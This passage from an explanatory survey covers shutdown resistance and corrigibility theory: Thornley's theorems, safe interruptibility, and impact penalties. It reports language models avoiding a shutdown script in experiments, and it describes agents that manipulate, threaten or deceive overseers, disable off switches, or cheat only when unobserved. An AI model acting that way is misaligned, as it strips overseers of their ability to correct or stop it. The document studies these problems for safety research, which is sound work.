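The shares also count reward functions without measuring how likely training is to produce them. Thorstad objects to treating such counts as probabilities in a related theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in training. In his example, someone who comes across an unattended albino snake could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Having several other options does little to lower the chance that they will walk away, because experience has taught them not to steal, even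 though they have never met this kind of snake. Training could likewise make acceptance of correction much more common than 1/*n*, or much rarer.

### Scoring the journey as well as the ending

The constant-reward result applies to agents that care only about the last step. TurnTrout found that rewarding the last action as well makes no difference, but did not analyse rewards spread over all ten steps. With such rewards, an agent could get 2, 1 or 0 for finishing at A, B or C, and lose 100 if it ever takes the action *disable*. Accepting a correction to C then gives it 0, while disabling the correction gives it at most −98. This agent is strictly corrigible to every correction and still prefers A to B and B to C.

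TurnTrout regarded such a penalty as "a hacky prohibition" and not a deep solution. A reader answered that the proof shows why designers may need one. Corrigibility depends on how an agent reaches an outcome, which a score for the outcome alone doesn't measure. But the penalty covers only one action, so if the agent could also persuade its designers not to send it to C, it would gain 2 and incur no penalty.

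Another reader used a hallway to illustrate the point about destinations. A switch controls whether an agent walks to the right end or the left end. If someone flips the switch and later flips it back, the agent passes the same spot walking right, then left, then right again. If each position has a fixed score, those moves can't all be improvements. An agent that replaced its utility function at every flip could still behave this way.

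A penalty can also depend on how the environment works. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing leads to shutdown within two steps, disabling the off switch preserves abilities the agent would otherwise lose, so the penalty is large. TurnTrout reports that this works in a somewhat narrow range of situations and does not consider it a solution.

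In May 2023 TurnTrout added a warning to the post, saying that its technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment". The post treats a reward function as the agent's goal and assumes that the agent pursues it optimally. In real training, reward usually adjusts the network, and the resulting agent may care about something else and pursue it imperfectly. Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. They considered decision procedures ranging from optimal to random and found that power-seeking tendencies arise when a procedure is easy to redirect towards different goals.

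The algebra still applies despite the warning if R is the trained agent's own utility function. But then we need evidence other than the training reward that the agent has such a function and that it is defined only over final states.

### When a preference becomes an action

Thornley starts from the preferences of an agent that has finished training, so his theorems do not depend on what reward does. They concern *trajectories*, which are whole sequences of states and actions, and *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to trajectories based on the agent's own beliefs. Each theorem assumes some of the following conditions.

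| Condition | What it requires | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent ranks two lotteries the same way whatever else is on offer. | First, Second, Third |
| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. | First, Second, Third |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses this to work out what its present actions lead to. | First |
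| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Two trajectories are exactly tied if they differ only in what the agent did about the button. | First |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between tied lotteries makes no difference. | First |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance. | First |
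| Completeness | The agent has no preferential gaps. | Second, Third |
| Pareto Indifference | Two trajectories are exactly tied if they have the same utility at every step and a button press at the same step. | Third |
| Patience | The agent accepts a certain loss now for a certain larger gain later, and turns down a certain gain now that brings a certain loss later. | Third |

The First Theorem is about what Thornley calls a *shutdown-influencing state*, in which the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The choice affects only the probability of a press, and the agent shuts down immediately if the button is pressed.

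Take an agent whose job is to discover facts. It expects to end up with 4 facts if someone presses the button and 10 if nobody does. The chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Suppose that it prefers the lottery without a press. The proof then runs as follows:

1. By Backward Induction, the agent treats leaving the button alone as a 50% chance of 10 facts and a 50% chance of 4. Preventing a press gives it a 90% chance of 10 facts, and causing one gives it a 10% chance.
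2. Ten facts after preventing a press and ten facts after leaving the button alone differ only in what the agent did about the button. By Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, they are tied, and so are the endings with 4 facts. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries extends these ties to the lotteries built from them.
3. The agent prefers 10 facts to 4, so by Better Chances it prefers a 90% chance of 10 facts to a 50% or a 10% chance.
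4. Transitivity joins the preferences to the ties. The agent prefers preventing a press to both other options.

Option Set Independence allows the proof to compare two options at a time and ignore the third. Thornley also assumes that an agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one, so this agent reliably tries to prevent a press. If it preferred shutting down with 4 facts, the same steps would show that it tries to cause a press.

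The expected number of facts is 7 if the agent leaves the button alone, 9.4 if it prevents a press and 4.6 if it causes one. The theorem requires only a ranking of the two endings, not these averages or a utility function, so it covers many agents that do not maximise expected utility.

### Why useful agents have few ties

The First Theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows that a useful agent can only rarely lack such a preference. Suppose an agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and has no preference between X and Y. Then it prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X. The same holds with X and Y swapped.

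If an agent has no preference between two options, Completeness implies that it is exactly indifferent between them. Transitivity then implies that it prefers any option it ranks above one of them to the other as well.

Suppose the fact-finding agent can have a short life or a long one, and can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. Thornley takes the simplest case of a useful agent, one that always prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. If a short life with 4 facts ties with a long life with 5, a short life with 5 facts must be better than that long life, and a short life with 3 must be worse. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one, at most 6 are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

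Ties are even rarer when the agent makes finer distinctions. If it could discover anywhere from 0 to 100 facts, there would be 10,201 pairs and at most 101 ties, or about 1%. An agent could avoid this by caring less about how many facts it discovers, but then it would be less useful. An agent that doesn't care at all can regard every short life as tied with every long one, much like the agent with a constant reward.

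In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) compares an agent's exact indifference between a short life and a long one to a knife edge, because a slight change to either life can lead the agent to resist or seek shutdown.

### What patience adds

An agent can have a preference about the button without causing trouble if it would lose more than it gained by meddling. For example, guarding the button takes time that the agent could spend discovering facts. The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to influence the button, which depends on how patient the agent is.

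Write ⟨10, 10, …⟩ for a life in which the agent discovers 10 facts at the first step, 10 at the second and then carries on. Write ⟨10, shutdown⟩ for one in which it discovers 10 facts and shuts down at the second step. Suppose that the agent is patient in two ways:

- it prefers ⟨9, 12, …⟩ to ⟨10, 10, …⟩, giving up 1 fact now for 2 more later, and
- it prefers ⟨10, 10, …⟩ to ⟨11, 8, …⟩, turning down 1 more fact now because it would cost 2 later.

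By Completeness, the agent either likes ⟨10, 10, …⟩ at least as much as ⟨10, shutdown⟩, or prefers shutdown. If it likes ⟨10, 10, …⟩ at least as much, then by Transitivity it prefers ⟨9, 12, …⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, so it would give up a fact at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second. If it prefers shutdown, then it also prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨11, 8, …⟩, so it would give up a fact to cause shutdown. If it is indifferent between carrying on and shutting down, it would do either. Unlike in the First Theorem, indifference does not stop the agent from interfering with the button.

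Pareto Indifference allows these lists of numbers to represent whole lives. Thornley states the theorem for losses and gains of any size, with any number of steps between them. The less extra gain an agent demands for waiting, the more it will sacrifice to influence whether the button is pressed.

In his own example, an agent that isn't hopelessly short-sighted should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If it also doesn't mind whether it shuts down now or after one more step in which it discovers nothing, it would give up all 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown and discover the 101. A perfectly patient agent, which doesn't care when it discovers a fact, would give up as many as 100.

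Designers could train an agent to be impatient, for instance by giving it less reward for later discoveries. Thornley finds this promising, but an impatient agent turns down many worthwhile long projects. The designers would also have to ensure that tampering with the button always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. The theorem gives the size of the sacrifice an agent would make, but not the size of the sacrifice tampering would require in practice.

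### Which conditions could a designer give up?

For each condition, Thornley asks whether designers could train a useful agent that violates it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent under control. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

An agent that violates Backward Induction doesn't think even one step ahead. One that violates Better Chances may not care whether a good outcome becomes more likely. It might be possible to train useful agents that violate Transitivity or Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, but he doesn't see how these violations would stop them from tampering with the button.

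Armstrong's correction term gives up Option Set Independence. Suppose an agent can shut down or carry on for a utility of 1, and the correction makes it indifferent between the two. Now add the option of carrying on for a utility of 2. The correction makes the agent indifferent between shutdown and this new option, so the agent now prefers shutdown to carrying on for a utility of 1. Thornley thinks this approach shows some promise, but it has the faults that Soares and colleagues found.

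The two remaining candidates are Completeness, which Thornley's own proposal gives up, and Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, which an agent violates if it objects to button tampering in itself.

### An agent that has been asked to stop

Thorstad argues that the First Theorem leaves out the important fact that people usually say when they want an agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but when Thorstad tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. The theorem derives what an agent does about a button from the preferences it has before anyone has asked it for anything, and those preferences may be a poor guide to what it does after a request.

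He therefore adds a first step, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The agent hears the request before deciding what to do about the button. This can make a difference in two ways.

A shutdown request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the fact-finding agent also scores a catastrophe at −1,000. At first it thinks carrying on has a 0.1% chance of causing one. Carrying on is then worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9, which is better than shutting down with 4 facts. A shutdown request from its worried operators raises its estimate to 2%. Carrying on is now worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or about −10, so the agent would rather shut down.

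This is compatible with all six conditions of the First Theorem, and the theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will try to cause the shutdown button to be pressed. Thorstad's requirements allow this, since they don't ban causing shutdown requests, but Thornley's don't.

A request to stop can also change what it means for an agent to prevent a button press. An agent that respects human wishes may not care whether it prevented a press when nobody had asked it to stop, but it will care if someone had. It then violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem no longer applies to it.

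Thorstad challenges the claim that it is difficult to build a competent agent that can be stopped before it causes an existential catastrophe. He argues that deriving this claim from the theorem would require showing that agents will be badly confused about human wishes, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people express them emphatically. Thornley argues only that it is hard to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad notes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, but is no threat to his life.

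An experiment Thorstad discusses gives some support to both. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt also told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling the models that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening, eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

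A clear request changed how these models behaved, as Thorstad's argument predicts. But the same instruction worked almost perfectly on two models and left the third resisting most of the time, which only testing could have revealed. As Thorstad points out, the task also involved no serious harm, so it is weak evidence for or against catastrophes.

### Training an agent to leave the button alone

Thornley had considered agents that object to tampering, and gave two reasons for not relying on them.

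The agent's aversion to interfering with the button might not be general enough. Designers could put the agent in situations where it can block someone's access to the button, and give it less reward when it does. After enough training it would let people through. But it could still hide behaviour that would make people want to press the button, talk them out of it with misleading arguments, threaten them, build a decoy button, or get another agent to do the blocking. Designers could train against each of these and still not know whether the agent had learned to leave the button alone or just a list of forbidden tricks. A patient agent would also have reason to spend resources looking for a trick that wasn't on the list.

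The aversion might also be too weak. Suppose the agent counts tampering as a loss of 3 facts. In the earlier example, preventing a press is then worth 9.4 − 3 = 6.4, and leaving the button alone is worth 7, so the agent leaves it alone. Now suppose the agent gets a chance to discover 20 facts instead of 10 if nobody presses the button. Leaving the button alone is now worth 12, and preventing a press is worth 18.4 − 3 = 15.4, so the agent tampers with the button even though it behaved well throughout training.

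In his 2025 paper, Thornley adds that an aversion to resisting shutdown is hard to teach because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. An agent resists if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying its user. Developers might reward the wrong behaviour, or reward the right behaviour but teach the wrong lesson. They can't check what the agent has learned, and it might start working against them partway through training. Thornley still thinks this aversion is a good target and probably a second line of defence, after training agents to do what people want.

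Thorstad replies that designers need to train this aversion only if agents would otherwise be disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. An agent with ordinary concern for people would already have a reason to leave the button alone when asked. This is a fair objection to treating the theorem as evidence that disaster is likely. It is less effective against Thornley's narrower claim that no one can yet be sure an agent's aversion will hold in situations its training didn't cover. Ordinary concern for people also comes from training, and it could have the same gaps or be too weak.

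### The assumption each result needs most

TurnTrout's result requires the assumption that the agent's score depends only on where it finishes, regardless of whether anyone corrected it. If the agent also loses 100 points for disabling correction, it can accept every correction and keep its preferences.

The First Theorem depends on Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. The agent that counts tampering as a loss of 3 facts satisfies the other five conditions and prefers 10 facts to 4, yet it leaves the button alone. It does so only while the stakes are low, but that is enough to show that the theorem fails without this condition.

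The Second Theorem depends on Completeness. An agent that compares only lives of the same length can always prefer 5 facts to 4 when the lengths match, and have no preference in any of the 36 pairs of one short and one long life. The Third Theorem also depends on Completeness, because its proof begins by ranking carrying on against shutting down. It also requires the agent to have some patience, which a designer can't give up entirely. An agent with no patience would never accept less now for more later, and Thornley expects that it would look to us as if it were "flailing wildly".

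## Can an agent be interrupted at will and still learn its task?

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid its off button even if it has no preferences about the button itself. Each time someone stops the agent, it loses reward and learns from the loss, so it may come to avoid whatever it tends to be doing when people stop it.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important task of carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The shutdowns changed what the robot learned even though the reward function was correct.

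Deleting interrupted episodes from an agent's experience can lead it to choose a worse action. The forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which an agent chooses between action b, worth 1/2, and action a, worth 1/3 on average. Action a leads either to a good ending worth 2/3 or to a worse one, where someone always interrupts the agent. If the designer deletes every interrupted episode, only the good endings of action a remain, so it seems to be worth 2/3. The agent then switches to action a, and people have to interrupt it more often.

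### Making the interruption part of the agent

Orseau and Armstrong keep the data and treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- a function I, which gives the probability that the current situation calls for an interruption, for example when an operator sends a signal
- an interruption policy, such as stepping back from a cliff or stopping all movement
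- a number θ<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1, which limits how reliably the agent responds at step t.

Any ordinary policy π then becomes an *interruptible policy*. At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ<sub>t</sub> × I, and π otherwise. If an operator's signal sets I to 1, θ<sub>t</sub> is the chance that the agent obeys the signal, not that the operator sends it.

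A policy π is *safely interruptible* if, for every choice of I and interruption policy, there is a sequence θ<sub>t</sub> that rises to 1 and for which

V\*(h<sub>t</sub>) − V<sup>π</sup>(h<sub>t</sub>) → 0.

Here h<sub>t</sub> is the agent's history up to step t, including its interruptions. V\* is the most reward it could expect from there if nobody interrupted it again, and V<sup>π</sup> is what it would get by following π. A weaker version requires only that the average gap between the two over time go to zero.

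This definition requires usefulness, because a robot meets it only if it eventually chooses as well as one that nobody will ever interrupt. A robot that never moves is easy to interrupt, but it fails because the gap between its reward and the best possible reward never closes.

An agent that already follows the best uninterrupted policy passes immediately, because its gap is always zero. An agent that plans around its interruptions can fail, as Orseau and Armstrong prove with two states and a discount rate of 0.5 per step. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and takes it to the second state. There, a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns nothing. Starting from the first state, the values are:

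- always a, with no interruptions: 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2
- always a, when the agent obeys half its interruptions: less than 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75
- always b: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

An agent that expects interruptions does best by staying in the first state, where they never happen. This leaves a permanent gap of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the agent fails even the weaker version of the definition.

A warehouse robot that passes will keep going out in the rain, so someone will have to keep carrying it back. It earns 0.5 per trip when it could earn 0.6 indoors, so its safety tax is 0.1.

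### Why the agent must sometimes ignore the button

Suppose the operators stop the robot every time it reaches the warehouse door, and it always obeys. It never finds out whether carrying in a box earns 1 or 0.1, so it isn't guaranteed to learn the right policy in both cases. The requirements are then inconsistent for an agent that has to learn its task. Without the usefulness condition, a robot that stood at the door forever would satisfy them.

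Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by making the probability that the agent obeys an interruption start low and rise towards 1. On its nth visit to a state, the agent explores at random with probability c/√n and obeys an interruption with probability 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The chance that it ignores an interruption and also explores is cc′/n. This shrinks towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

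With c′ = 1, the agent ignores one interruption in ten on its hundredth visit to a state and one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. With a smaller c′, it ignores fewer interruptions but learns more slowly.

Useful agents can satisfy these requirements, and the problem of trivial agents returns only if the designer requires perfect obedience from the start.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa doesn't

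Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of *Q-values*, which estimate the total reward that will follow from taking each action in each state. After every step, Q-learning moves the entry for the action just taken towards

r + γ × (the highest Q-value in the next state),

where r is the reward and γ is the discount rate. Sarsa instead uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next, which may be one that an interruption has forced on it.

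In the two-state example, Q-learning's value for a in the first state is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and its value for b is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so it settles on a. Interruptions affect which entries it updates, but not the values those entries approach. Sarsa's estimates include the forced action that earns nothing, so as obedience becomes certain, its value for a falls to 1.5 or less, and it settles on b, which is worth 1.8.

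Sarsa needs only a small change to learn its task despite interruptions. When it updates its table, it should use a next action drawn from its own policy, even if an interruption has forced it to take a different one. The proofs for Q-learning and this modified Sarsa assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that rewards are bounded.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small test of this problem. An agent has to go through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being held until the episode ends, unless it first takes a longer route to a button that disables the interruption. They attributed differences in the algorithms' behavior to whether an algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or can learn the value of a different policy, as Q-learning does.

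Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether the quantity it optimises includes their effects. Whether it learns about its own policy isn't the deciding factor, because the modified Sarsa does this and still ignores interruptions. In their tests, Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the off switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, which searches for whichever policy earns the most reward in practice. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly for a policy could easily be made safe, and this evolution strategy isn't safe as it stands.

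### What an agent misses by ignoring interruptions

Langlois and Everitt also tested the algorithms on a grid with a bottle of whisky. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random, so the goal is harder to reach. The two algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that had disabled the switch avoided it. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores harmful changes, unless the designer can present those as part of the environment.

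In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and stopped the agent if it cheated in the simulation. Q-learning always tried to cheat and got caught, so it received little reward. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat on the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is better here because the supervisor can tell from its cheating that the reward function is wrong.

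Operators also don't always want an agent to ignore interruptions. If they switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong think such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Can a planner ignore interruptions too?

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for an idealised planner that faces any deterministic environment a computer program could produce. No real computer could run this planner. It has a numbered list of all such environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits what it has seen. It occasionally acts at random, for stretches that slowly get longer.

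New evidence can only move the planner further down the list, but never past the true environment, so it eventually settles on one environment. If its policy for that environment kept falling well short of the best policy, some short sequence of actions would expose the mistake. The planner will eventually try that sequence by chance in a random run that nobody interrupts. Its average gap therefore goes to zero, so the planner is safely interruptible in the weaker sense.

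The planner's chance of obeying an interruption at step t is 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which rises over time, but after a million steps it still ignores about 7% of interruptions. An earlier version explored less often and would have needed to ignore about 38% at that point.

Orseau and Armstrong present this planner as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. Yudkowsky objects in *Interruptibility* (2017) that their method changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption. An agent that pursues goals and foresees being switched off still has a reason to prevent the shutdown and no reason to keep the code that makes it interruptible.

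The objection limits what the theorem covers but doesn't refute it. In the mathematics, interruptions happen inside the agent. The environments on the planner's list don't include them, so the planner doesn't resist them. A real off switch is an object in the world, and a planner with an accurate model of its own hardware could predict what pressing the switch would do.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. Such a mechanism would make the warehouse robot stop when told to, but it wouldn't keep the robot from learning to stay indoors.

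Other recent work examines how well a system performs after an interruption. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that reasoning models that do well under static conditions can do much worse when someone cuts their time short or changes the problem midway. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), Conrad, Panda and colleagues found that simulated drones were more likely to crash after a pilot or safety system took over and then handed back control. During the override, the drone's memory kept updating on manoeuvres it hadn't chosen. The best of three redesigned memories reduced these later collisions by 74%. Safe interruptibility doesn't rule out such crashes, because it only constrains how the agent behaves in the long run.

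### When one agent learns from another's interruptions

Agents that are safely interruptible on their own may not be safely interruptible when they learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is too close, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow dangerously closely, and Adam can't safely brake even when there is snow on the road.

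The original definition compares an agent with the best policy, but in a group the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with two conditions:

1. The agents try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often, even as their obedience rises to certainty.
2. Given the agents' current Q-values, the state and the actions whose values they are learning, the next update doesn't depend on how likely the agents are to obey interruptions.

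Q-learning meets these conditions if each agent sees what all the others do and keeps a separate value for every combination of actions. But with ten agents and four actions each, every agent needs a table with 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, entries per state.

Agents that record only their own actions fail because interrupting one agent changes the rewards another receives. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. The second agent prefers 1 and plays 0 only when it explores, which is 10% of the time, so the first agent is rewarded 10% of the time when it plays 0. If the second agent is then interrupted each round with an instruction to play 1, and obeys 90% of the time, the first agent's success rate with 0 falls to 1%. The first agent can't tell why, because it has no record of what the second agent did.

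These agents can pass if they receive a signal whenever any agent has been interrupted and discard what happened at that step. This avoids the bias in the forum post's example, where the designer deleted episodes according to how they turned out. Given the state and everyone's actions, the outcome of a step doesn't depend on whether there was an interruption.

The new definition no longer requires agents to be useful, though. An agent that explored but never changed its Q-values would meet both conditions without learning anything. The Q-learning agents are useful because of their learning rule, and even with it, interruptions can influence which of several stable outcomes a group reaches.

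### An agent that has to try everything

Orseau and Armstrong suggest interrupting a robot at the edge of a cliff. Suppose the robot has four actions, one of which is stepping off, and both constants in the exploration schedule are 1. On its nth visit to the edge, the chance that it ignores the interruption and steps off at random is 1/(4n). After 10,000 visits, the chance that it has never stepped off is about 8%. Smaller constants delay the fall, but the robot will still eventually step off if it keeps returning to the edge.

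The Q-learning theorem assumes that the agent can always get back to where it was, which rules out real cliffs. The theorem about the idealised planner doesn't assume this, but its usefulness condition is *asymptotic optimality*, which compares an agent with the best it could do *from where it is now*. A robot lying broken at the bottom of a cliff meets this condition, because nothing it could do would earn more.

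*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that the condition also pushes agents towards such disasters. The proof covers agents that must become optimal in every environment with computable probabilities. It assumes that the true environment offers no way to stay close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

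Suppose such an agent keeps getting the chance to carry out some plan, but tries it only five times. Another possible environment is identical to the real one, except that a sixth attempt would bring maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same experience in both, so in the other environment it would also stop after five attempts, miss this reward and never become optimal. To be optimal in every environment, it must therefore keep trying every plan that it keeps getting a chance to try.

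Some plans may destroy the agent. If each attempt at such a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. So with probability 1, the agent either is eventually destroyed or ends up with no recognisable opportunity to risk destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities to reach it. They acknowledge that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which may never have been able to destroy itself. The weaker, averaged version of optimality leads to nearly the same result.

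In a dangerous environment, this usefulness condition has only degenerate solutions. The argument applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent that already knew that stepping off a cliff is never beneficial wouldn't have to keep testing whether it is.

### Safer standards of usefulness

Alternatively, the agent can weigh the possible environments by how likely they are and maximise its expected reward. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that such agents aren't even weakly asymptotically optimal when the range of environments is too general. Cohen and colleagues give an example that shows why this may be good. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing at first, but may start giving 1 at some unknown time. Trying the second action once at the start raises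 the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. How much risk such an agent takes depends on the probabilities it starts with. Researchers still use asymptotic guarantees, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that its agent eventually comes within a small margin of optimal.

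Cohen and colleagues prefer to leave exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor when it expects to learn enough by doing so. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with traps where an agent loses 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

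But Mentee's guarantee also compares Mentee with its mentor starting from whatever state Mentee has reached, and Mentee could still make a fatal mistake while acting on its own. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a stricter comparison, in which the agent and the mentor start in the same state and each follow their own path. An agent that ruins its prospects early therefore falls further behind the mentor at every step.

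They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent can't tell which is which. They prove that if the agent has a mentor, its average shortfall per step can go to zero while it asks for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent and there are infinitely many possible states. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. It guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor, who may be far from optimal.

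## Do guarantees that must hold in every case leave the agent anything useful to do?

A mentor can keep a learning agent away only from traps the mentor knows about. Researchers have also looked for guarantees that don't depend on anyone's knowledge of the particular case. One would limit an agent's side effects whatever people value. Another would give the agent a simplified reward function that never ranks two ways of behaving in the wrong order.

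### Putting a price on side effects

A side effect is a change to the world that an agent didn't need to make to do its task. If a robot crossing a room breaks a vase it could have gone around, the broken vase is a side effect. The designer could forbid breaking vases, but would then have to list everything else in the room that the robot shouldn't damage. An *impact penalty* avoids the need for a list by penalizing the agent for any large change, good or bad.

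In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measure the size of a change by how much it affects the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. People's real goal is probably among those affected, even if nobody has written it down.

Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task reward R. Let Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) be the most it could expect to earn under the i-th auxiliary function after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

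Penalty(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises the total of

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Scale(s) is the sum of all the Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅), and the designer chooses λ, which sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 8 and 2 if it does nothing, so Scale is 20. Going around the vase changes these values to 9, 8 and 3, for a penalty of 2. Going straight through the vase changes them to 0, 0 and 2, for a penalty of 18. With λ = 0.67, the robot loses about 0.07 for going around and 0.60 for going straight through. If crossing the room earns 1 either way, it goes around.

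The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would let an agent avoid shutdown for free.

The penalty also depends on what the agent compares the world with. An agent that compares it with the starting state is penalized even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. One that compares it with a world where it never acted might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and put the vase back to be destroyed. Turner and colleagues therefore compare acting with not acting at each step. The agent can then always avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

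Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids with randomly generated auxiliary functions, and as few as five prevented side effects. But when λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing under any auxiliary function. The penalty for reaching the goal therefore equaled Scale, which left a reward of 1 − λ, or 0.33 when λ = 0.67 and −0.5 when λ = 1.5. When λ was very small, the agent caused side effects. They suggest that a designer could lower λ gradually until the agent does something useful.

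*Doing nothing* is easy to define in a gridworld but much harder to define for a system running a factory. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures still apply only to relatively simple environments, partly because the measures require the state of the world to be observable.

### A penalty of 1.01

Turner had proposed a more ambitious version in 2018, intended for arbitrarily capable agents. He also listed sixteen properties that an impact measure should have. For example, it should not depend on human values, should work in any environment a computer could simulate, and should penalise every objectively large impact. He thought a measure could have all sixteen.

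Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a useless penalty already came close to meeting the requirements. It subtracts 1.01 from the agent's utility if the agent does anything and nothing if it doesn't act. Turner's utilities run from 0 to 1, so acting is worth at most 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, while inaction is worth at least 0. The agent therefore never acts, whatever its goal.

Shah thought this penalty failed only the requirement that the measure capture a natural, crisply defined concept. Even that failure was debatable, because it is fairly natural to say that anything other than inaction has an impact.

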